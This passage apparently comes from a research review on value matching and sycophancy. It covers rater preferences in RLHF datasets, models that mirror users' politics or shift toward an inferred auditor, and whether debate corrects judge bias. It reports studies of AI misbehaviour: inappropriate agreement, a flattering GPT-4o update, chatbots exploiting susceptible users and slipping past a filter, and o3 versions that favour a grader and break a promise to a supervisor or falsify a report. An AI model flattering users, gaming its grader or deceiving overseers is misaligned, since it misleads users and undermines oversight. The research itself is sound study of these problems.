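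The contrast on moral claims fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that author-coupled labelling, in which people judge answers to their own questions, rewards sycophancy. Chatbot Arena collects its votes this way. But the datasets differ in other ways. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement, and the two answers its voters compare usually come from different models. Community Alignment's annotators may also have seen their task as weighing values rather than picking a favorite. They didn't always resist agreement, either. Among annotators in the United States, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1%, based on 375 comparisons.

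The many ties also make the preference look weaker than it is, because a reward model learns little from them. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer showed inappropriate agreement in 8.8% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 6.4%. When just one answer had this fault, raters chose it about 58% of the time. The figure is about 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, the preference is about as strong as the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found, so the two studies differ more in interpretation than in their numbers.

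These percentages do not control for warmth, length or other qualities that may have made the agreeable answers attractive. The overall agreeability gaps were also positive in all three datasets when two other language models did the grading. However, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or on whether the pair was tied, only 54% to 61% of the time.

Raters also disliked answers that challenged a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer had this fault in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the preferred answer had it in 2.2%. That preference is reasonable, but a reward model could learn from it that disagreement is bad in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern that valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even when raters had good reason to agree. They did not test this by training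 models on the three datasets.

Claims based on faith or values are the most relevant to value matching. In the US part of Community Alignment, raters preferred the answer that was more agreeable towards such claims in 17.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 18.1%. The sample has only 138 comparisons, and the analysis does not show which raters shared the user's faith or values.

### Raters' politics and identity

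In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied whether raters' backgrounds affect their ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers from a common pool of 1,761 answers to prompts related to gender. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness and 28% higher for sensitivity, but politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

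Ali and colleagues then trained models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on liberals' feedback improved 5.0 percentage points more on the measure of emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback. Changing the raters can therefore change a model even if the prompts and answers stay the same.

This does not yet show that raters reward agreement with their own values. The researchers did not sort the answers by the values expressed in them, so conservatives may have given higher scores because they were more lenient overall, not because they preferred different answers. People within each political group also disagreed a great deal, so party or ideology is a crude guide to what an individual rater will like.

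Raters can favor answers that express their own values only if they see such answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and showed each person 20 everyday prompts. For each prompt, people chose among four answers: two that expressed opposed values, a balanced one, and a language model's default answer.

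In every country, people's choices ranged widely from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average included a traditional answer. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

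A religious rater who sees four secular answers has no way to show a preference for a religious one. So the older datasets may contain little evidence that raters prefer answers that match their own views because the answers are too alike. Zhang and colleagues used the method that produces more varied answers to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons.

In the survey, the researchers inferred each person's values from the answers that person chose, so using those values to explain the same choices would be circular. A researcher could avoid this by estimating a person's values from half of the prompts and predicting their choices on the other half. Accurate predictions would show that people consistently prefer answers that express certain values, but not that they overlook flaws in those answers.

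*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) examines ratings of Community Notes, the fact-checking notes that users of the social network X attach to posts. It also infers raters' viewpoints, dividing them into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups using a score based on how they rate notes. Notes written by a language model had an advantage over human-written notes in all three groups, and the advantage was largest among neutral raters. Political value matching is an unlikely explanation, because a note that echoed one side's politics should have lost support on the other.

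*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records raters' values separately from their ratings. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first described their core beliefs in their own words and gave details such as religion and ethnicity, but not political affiliation. They then talked to language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. For some conversations, the researchers asked them to raise something that reflected their values or that people in their community would disagree about.

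Kirk and colleagues asked participants what mattered in an AI model. Participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with their own values averaged only 54, with wide disagreement. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring a particular answer, so a rater who says that shared values don't matter may still reward them. The researchers suggest that features of the conversations, the models or the task may explain the mismatch.

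PRISM has two drawbacks for studying self-agreement. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the user and the rater were always the same person. The answers came from 21 models but were still too similar, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard methods could not use them to train a model to favor traditional over secular values, or security over self-expression.

### Whose opinions do reward models favor?

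Researchers can also look for raters' values in the models trained on their choices. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. They scored how closely each model's probabilities for the possible answers matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, with 1 being a perfect match.

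Santurkar and colleagues found that, overall, models tuned on human feedback shifted towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. They scored how closely each model's opinions matched those of different groups, with higher scores meaning a closer match. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, scored 0.721 and 0.683, so it was further from both groups, especially conservatives. These models are now old, and the study tested the finished language models, not the reward models that helped train them.

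Reward models can show a different pattern. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from the same collection. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare them with survey responses. The models tended to rank the demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South with less formal education and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompts that asked the models to favor a particular group's opinions did not remove the bias.

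The two studies tested different models, so their differing results on education do not contradict each other. The measure may also be biased toward groups whose members disagree with one another. A reward model that splits its preference 55% to 45% between two answers is 5 points away from an evenly split group and 35 points away from a group that favors the first answer 90% to 10%, even though the model and the second group prefer the same answer. A close match can therefore come from weak preferences instead of shared ones. Neither study compared the models' opinions with those of the people who rated their training data.

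### Slant from pretraining

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so some of its leanings may predate the ratings. To measure this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. They then had each one score individual words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

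The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. Ten published reward models followed the same pattern, with "Freedom" among the top answers for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. For positive questions, the published Llama models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The language models showed the same split between achievement and relationships before being turned into reward models.

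If these preferences carry over from single words to whole texts, two developers with identical ratings could reward different school lunch memos for reasons unrelated to the raters. One reward model might score a memo about fairness higher, while the other might give the higher score to a memo about caring for hungry children.

Ratings reduced the inherited difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and that many still did not close the gap between either Llama or Gemma and a third family, Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original language model.

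Political leanings also seem to come from more than one stage of training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations already leaned left, though usually less than conversational models' did. Post-training apparently strengthened the slant, but that stage includes imitating example answers as well as learning from ratings, so raters may not be responsible for the whole increase.

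*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which collected 30,990 responses from six models, argues that models adjust their answers to the kind of person they infer is testing them. A left-leaning score could then partly reflect a model's guess about the researcher rather than a fixed opinion.

Researchers can separate the influence of raters from that of pretraining by changing one at a time. If they train copies of one language model on ratings from different groups, any consistent difference between the copies comes from the ratings. Ali and colleagues did this with seven language models, though not with reward models. Christian and colleagues kept the ratings the same and changed the starting model. An experiment that varied both could show how many ratings it takes for a group's values to outweigh those the model started with.

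### What a direct test would need

Only PRISM and the data from Ali and colleagues include both the raters' choices and an independent measure of their values or politics. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena include the choices but no such measure.

| Data | Information about the rater's values | Relation of rater to user | Main obstacle to testing self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Own description of beliefs, religion | Same person | Can't separate agreement with the user from agreement with the rater |
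| Ali and colleagues | Political leaning | Different people | Answers not sorted by the values they express |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | Inferred from choices | Different people | No independent measure of values |
| *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* | Inferred from ratings | No user prompt | No independent measure of values |

A direct test would measure raters' values in advance, then have them judge answers to prompts by users who either share their view or oppose it. Suppose support for the user adds s to the log-odds that a rater picks the answer agreeing with the user, and that agreement with the rater's own view adds a:

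Rater shares the user's view: log-odds = s + a

Rater opposes the user's view: log-odds = s − a

In an invented example, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons in the first group and 45% in the second, giving log-odds of 0.85 and −0.20. Half their sum gives s = 0.32 and half their difference gives a = 0.52, so self-agreement would be the stronger motive. When people rate answers to their own prompts, only the first equation, s + a = 0.85, is available, and many combinations of s and a satisfy it. The equations assume that each motive has the same strength in both groups. Researchers would need to check this, because people may be less willing to support a user whose view offends them.

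The answers would have to differ in moral vocabulary but be equally good in other respects, or raters might prefer the answer on their own side because it contains better evidence. To test for value exploitation as well, the researchers would have to plant errors in some of the answers.

The first part of such a test could be fairly small. About 540 independent comparisons, split evenly between raters who share the user's view and raters who oppose it, would give an 80% chance of detecting raters' preference for their own view at the usual significance threshold. This assumes that raters choose the answer that matches their own view 56% of the time and have no wish to support the user. The researchers would need more comparisons if each person rated many answers, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

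## Do trained models mirror the values of their users and judges?

A trained model may not have learned what raters reward, so researchers also test models directly. They usually tell a model something about a person and check whether its answers move toward that person's views.

A model's answers can shift for several reasons. It may be following an instruction, as when a developer asks it to write for conservative readers. It may be playing a role, as when a prompt begins "You are a conservative senator". Or it may have learned in training that people reward answers that suit them, which is learned mirroring. The best evidence for learned mirroring comes from comparing a model before and after the training in question. Most tests cover only finished models, so they can show that a model adapts to people but not that it learned to do so from ratings.

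### Biographies, labels and opinions

Ethan Perez and colleagues built an early set of tests in 2022 by putting a short biography of the user before each question. According to *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), the tests came in three sets, which combined 32 user identities with questions about language technology, 9 with philosophy questions, and 58 with questions from a political quiz. Williams and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models tend to confirm users' beliefs and that RLHF may contribute. They add that in 2024 it was still unclear how much of the tendency came from RLHF and how much from the pretraining data.

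*GermanPartiesQA* (2024) gave models the name, party, gender and birth year of a German member of parliament, either as the user ("I am") or as the character to play ("You are"). With the "I am" prompts, all the models moved toward the positions of the politician's own party and similar parties, and away from those of distant parties. These prompts involved no role-play, and the models had to infer the politician's views from the name and party.

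When a user's biography includes both an identity and an opinion, researchers can't tell which one a model responds to. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas. In one version, the prompt said the user belonged to a political group defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", but gave no opinion on the issue. In another, the user argued for one side without revealing an identity. Three language models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

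All 13 models moved toward the politics of the group named in the label, and most moved toward a stated opinion. However, the models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between comments written for right-leaning and left-leaning users was 4.6 points with labels and 10.3 points with opinions. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points with labels and −5.2 points with opinions, so Kimi leaned away from users' stated opinions. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi's comments still moved 6.9 points to the right, matching a stereotype of the group instead of the user's own view.

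The wording of the prompts makes the results for labels harder to interpret. The prompt told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with a particular background and that it must not mention that background. A model could reasonably read this as a request to tailor the analysis discreetly, in which case the shift would come from following instructions. The results for opinions don't have this problem, because those prompts didn't describe the user.

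Fu and colleagues also had five of the models role-play a political persona. The persona often strongly affected where a model's comments fell on the political scale, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far information about the user then shifted the comments. A model playing a conservative still shifted for a liberal user about as much as it otherwise would, so role-play and adapting to the user seem to be largely separate effects.

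The dilemmas concerned policy, where values matter a great deal, but the comments also differed in how often they left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's, which readers on both sides could call a flaw. This happened in 9% of comments written without any information about the user, 20% of those written with a label, and 28% of those written with a stated opinion. These judgments also came from language models, whose average scores for political slant agreed only moderately with human scores in a check of 100 comments.

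*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* used a shorter cue. Six models answered 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Without a cue, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to 14–43%. With a matching sentence from a progressive Democrat, it was 85–93%.

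By the paper's main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. One explanation is that models that already lean left have little room to move further left. The models that started furthest left also shifted the most to the right, which the paper presents as a sign that models adapt to their audience. But the same pattern would appear if the cue brought every model to roughly the same position for some other reason. For example, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the person asking, but a model might respond as if it had been asked to role-play a conservative Republican.

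### Views revealed in conversation

People rarely introduce themselves to an assistant by political party. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, with 7,500 scripted conversations on six current assistants. The user mentioned a topic, explained their view over several messages and then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" The user pressed twice for a direct answer but never asked the assistant to take a particular side. The scripts for each topic differed only in the user's stated views, and Timoneda ran each version 50 times on each assistant.

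Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if the assistant gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides. Users' views fell into five levels, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The table shows how far the average answer moved toward the user's side with each level.

| Assistant | Answers refused | Shift per level | Answers behind the estimate |
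|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | 0 |

GPT-5.5 provides the strongest evidence of mirroring. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, so it agreed with liberals but offered conservatives a compromise. This difference would remain even if every answer it refused to give had gone against the pattern. The other estimates depend on the minority of cases in which an assistant took a position, and they would not hold under the same assumption.

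Whether an assistant gives a view at all can also depend on the user. Claude gave a view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% to everyone else. Those views were moderate on average, so Claude treated users differently without consistently agreeing with them. Counting refusals as neutral answers would have placed both Claude and Gemma near the middle of the scale and hidden this difference.

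Assistants mirrored users' tastes and values much more than their factual beliefs. GPT-5.5's average answers to users at opposite ends of the scale differed by about 5.1 points on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, 3.6 points on abortion and 0.02 points on whether climate change is serious and caused by humans. Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral also gave climate skeptics almost the same answers as everyone else. When a user expressed sympathy for Nazism, all six assistants condemned it.

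Grok was the main exception on climate. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers averaged 6.78 for strong skeptics, 8.35 for users who firmly accepted the science, and 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves. Mirroring cannot explain the whole drop for skeptics, because scores also fell for users who accepted the science. Gemma instead refused to take a position in nearly half of its answers to skeptics.

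The audit also tested whether assistants apply what they learn about a user to new subjects. After the abortion questions, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Grok's answers about guns followed the politics the user had shown on abortion. The other five assistants' answers did not, even though all six could correctly place the user on a scale from conservative to liberal when asked. Those five therefore had enough information to guess what the user would like to hear about guns.

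These results don't come from role-play or an instruction to agree. But the audit can't show what caused the mirroring, because a developer's written rules, example answers, human ratings and later filters could all contribute. The behavior can also change quickly between versions. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion in February 2026, it sided with both liberals and conservatives, but by July, Grok 4.3 sided only with conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, the average answer moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. Timoneda notes that nobody outside the company can tell whether it intended the change.

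Mirroring on abortion does not amount to value exploitation either. When a liberal and a conservative receive different answers to a question of values, neither answer is necessarily flawed. To find out whether one was, Timoneda would have had to check the facts and arguments in each answer as well as its position.

### Profiles and chat histories

Many assistants now store a profile of the user or retrieve past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this makes models agree when they should not, using their grader, which accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement. Each message fit one of 953 fictional people and made a claim about facts, morals, the user's own abilities or work, or the nature of AI. Fourteen models answered each message with different material placed before it.

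| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |
| Profile of the same person, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile of the same person, then that person's conversation | +3.53 |

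The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was about the same whether the user's claim had medium or high stakes, so a model may be no more careful with a profile when a mistake would harm the user more.

Personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement even when they came from a different person, which complicates the idea that models mirror the user. If a model were matching its answers to the user's values, a stranger's chat history should have been useless or misleading. The likelier explanation is that a long personal conversation makes a model more accommodating to whoever writes next. Length alone was not responsible, because the technical conversation was just as long and slightly reduced agreement.

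A study that finds more agreement after adding a user's real chat history could therefore mistake this general effect for mirroring. To isolate mirroring, researchers need to subtract the effect of adding someone else's history or profile. Almost all of the 6.97-point increase from profiles remains after that subtraction, because someone else's profile barely changed agreement, but very little of the increase from conversations may remain.

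Even the effect of profiles may not come from models mirroring users' values. The user's message already contained the claim, so a model did not need a profile to know what the user wanted to hear. A fitting profile could make the claim more believable, for example if the person had relevant experience, or make a correction seem more hurtful. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Nobody told the models to agree, and none of them was role-playing, but a developer who supplies a profile implies that the model should use it. Researchers would also need to report results for moral and factual claims separately to show whether the effect is specific to values.

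The experiment is nonetheless closer to value exploitation than the political tests are, because it counts only unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. Profiles led models to produce more flawed answers, but no person rated those answers, so the experiment doesn't show that users approve of them.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the users themselves judged the outputs. They read a model's explanations of ten political topics, written with or without access to their own chat history, and rated how closely each one reflected their political views. Real histories are a better guide to ordinary use than fictional profiles. But the rating measures how similar an explanation seems to the user's views, and a fair explanation can seem similar if it represents the user's side well.

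### Judges described in the prompt

The people in these experiments were users. To get a good verdict from a judge, a model has to consider someone who may not be part of the conversation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models take a judge's values into account when they can choose which side to argue. Some models argued against an opponent (debate), while others addressed the judge unopposed (consultancy).

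The researchers first asked four models for their views on 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which all the models gave consistent answers. They then asked each model to choose a side and described a judge likely to disagree with the model's own view. For instance, a model that had put duty above revenge would face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when the prompt included nothing about the judge's character.

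This result about values is clear, but it shows instruction-following more than a learned habit. The prompt told each model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and a human advocate given the same instructions might make the same choice. The experiment shows that models can use a judge's values when they have a description of those values and a reason to use it, but not whether they would do so when simply asked for their honest view.

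The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But the verdicts came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than the judge described in the prompt. The researchers had told Haiku to be objective and had given it no persona, so the result doesn't show that matching a judge's views is a poor strategy.

The apparent advantage of arguing sincerely may come from agreeing with the judge, Haiku. Haiku favored the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, even though different models argued each side. Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. On many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, most language models would probably give the same answer, so a model that argued for its own view was usually arguing for Haiku's as well.

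Another result fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had made for and against that model's own view, and it rated the arguments *against* the view as clearer and more relevant. If models won more often with their own views because they argued better for them, GPT-5 should have rated those arguments higher. But GPT-5 judged single arguments instead of whole debates, so its ratings are not directly comparable to the debate results.

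### Judges the model has to infer

Training prompts usually don't describe the evaluator, but a model may still implicitly guess who it is. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the researchers asked the six models to describe who was probably asking the survey questions. The models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of the descriptions, often because of the multiple-choice format.

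The researchers also asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". Without any cue about the user, the models picked the answer favored by Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the user was a progressive Democrat and 19% when the user was a conservative Republican. These results support the paper's argument that audit scores partly reflect the kind of user a model infers it is answering.

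If so, models can mirror the supposed values of an evaluator whom nobody has described. But the evidence is indirect. A model that leans left for other reasons might assume that the person asking agrees with it, as people often do. A model's reports about its guesses may also have little to do with how it produces its answers. When the researchers introduced the user as a university researcher studying AI, the answers hardly changed. That could mean the models had already assumed an academic was asking, or that an academic's presumed politics did not affect their answers.

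A better test would change what a model believes about its evaluator while leaving the prompt alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* did this for automated graders. The researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what a grader rewards and what another party wants. They then trained a model on the documents so that it would absorb the claims as background knowledge. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of how far the model sides with the grader is

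gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when the leadership prefers them)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. Giving the two parties opposing preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that everyone else shares it.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. On coding style, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less when neither party in the conflict was the grader. This makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, because that should have affected every pair of parties.

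To test honesty as well, the experiment required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
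| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks. The large gap therefore comes mostly from the other condition, where believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model behave much better. That improvement may last only as long as the model believes that a grader is checking for honesty. The gap widened similarly in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

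This is the strongest evidence that training can teach a model to follow a judge, because it compares versions of one model across a single training run, the test prompts did not state the judge's preference, and the model was not playing an assigned role. However, the versions tested had received no safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 behaved. The grader was an automated process with preferences the researchers had made up. Quotation marks are a matter of style, and honesty here was a scoring criterion, so the study concerns agreement with a judge's criteria. It leaves open whether the same training would make a model follow a human rater's religion or politics. An attempt to find the effect in the open model Olmo 3 failed.

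Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a second before-and-after comparison, using the rubrics that rewarded supportiveness, social harmony and other attractive values. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a judge that followed either one of these rubrics or a rubric favoring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics for attractive values and 36.9% with the rubrics for their opposites. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps, and was in the same direction for all 20 values.

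The model never saw the rubrics in the test, so it had learned the judge's preference from scores alone. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A neutral judge led to an inappropriate agreement rate of 37.9%, which suggests that most of the agreement was unrelated to the rubric.

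### Training on users' approval

The best-known case of training on users' own ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025 and began to withdraw on April 28. According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. A developer who tracked only approval would make the same mistake when reading the invented table of approval rates at the start.

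In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can enjoy an answer and click the thumbs-up button long before finding out whether the advice was any good. In its later account, OpenAI tentatively blamed a combination of changes, including one to how the model used memory. It had seen some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

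The episode is good evidence that a change in training made a deployed model more agreeable without anyone telling it to flatter users. It is weaker evidence that users' ratings were the main cause, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without them. The behavior also concerned users' feelings and plans more than their moral or political values. Users' approval could have taught the model to be warm to everyone without teaching it to recognize what each person believes.

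In 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to treat a susceptible minority of simulated users differently from the rest. In the experiment on political questions, the original model already agreed with users a great deal, and training on their approval made it agree even more. This increase in agreement about values was learned, since the researchers compared the same model before and after training. But they had designed the simulated users' feedback to reward agreement, so the experiment can't show how often real people would teach a model to do the same.

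Two obvious countermeasures had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests but did little to change their behavior toward susceptible users. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in some settings the chatbot learned a subtler way to earn approval that the second model did not recognize.

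Ordinary tests also failed to detect the difference in treatment. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. A test can't show how a model responds to the cues it has learned if the test doesn't include them. Developers would be more likely to find such behavior by asking the same question on behalf of many different users and comparing the answers, as Timoneda did, instead of averaging across all users.

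## Do debate and panels of judges correct for what a judge already believes?

When one model addresses one evaluator, nobody has an incentive to point out the wrong budget in the school lunch memo. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Because each system gains when the other loses, each has an incentive to point out the other's errors. AI safety researchers proposed the method so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

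### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the original debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the winner based on an instruction, such as to reward the most useful true statement. Training makes both agents better at winning. After training, developers can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

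"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped earlier might have felt sure of the answer while missing the fact that settled it. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

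An opponent of the lunch memo could multiply $1.08 million by three, which the judge can check in seconds. Complaining that the memo repeatedly invokes fairness to distract from its budget is riskier, because a judge who cares about fairness may hear the complaint as an attack on the principle. Debate probably works best against value matching when the opponent ignores the appeal and points out the error.

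Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on ratings, where the judge hears only one side. In some experiments the AI systems have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), they could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see.

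Irving and colleagues also listed reasons debate might fail, the first being that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both agents know to be true but the judge rejects. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, Bob may run out of turns before he can establish them. They call the judge's error belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by prior belief instead of by its logic.

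Skilled debaters would probably learn to influence a judge's existing bias. According to Irving and colleagues, this would help if reducing the bias is easier than amplifying it, and would hurt otherwise. They also asked whether debate could correct people's mistaken moral sentiments, but left the question open. They suggested remedies including taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, and identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably. The problem is still on the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Cognitive Science* lists moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision.

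### Mainstream and skeptical judges of COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Judges could question the AI systems, which had reference sources to cite.

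| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. The improvements in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy misled mainstream judges and helped skeptical ones. The 4.7-point difference could also be due to chance.

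Debate did better than consultancy overall mostly because having an opponent kept judges from being talked out of right answers. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in about 15% of debates and 31% of consultancies. Judges who started with a wrong answer ended with the right one in about 45% of debates and 46% of consultancies, so debate was no better at correcting mistakes.

In the sessions most like value matching, a lone consultant defended a wrong answer that the judge already held. Only 19% of those judges ended up with the right answer, compared with 45% in debate. Here an opponent did seem to correct mistakes, presumably because without one the judge heard nothing against the error. Consultants could also mislead judges without agreeing with them, and succeeded about half the time when they argued for a falsehood against a judge's correct answer.

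This was a mild test of prejudice, because a judge's general outlook seems to have had little influence on how they assessed the specific claims. Before hearing from any AI system, skeptics were only about three points less accurate than mainstream judges across all sessions. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so the percentages are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with language models that played individual personas, each with a demographic profile and beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for a model without a persona. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced systems. The result also suggests that the personas imitated people poorly. A faithful copy of a person would make that person's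 mistakes, so a persona judge that scores eight points higher is a poor way to predict which appeals will fool the person.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

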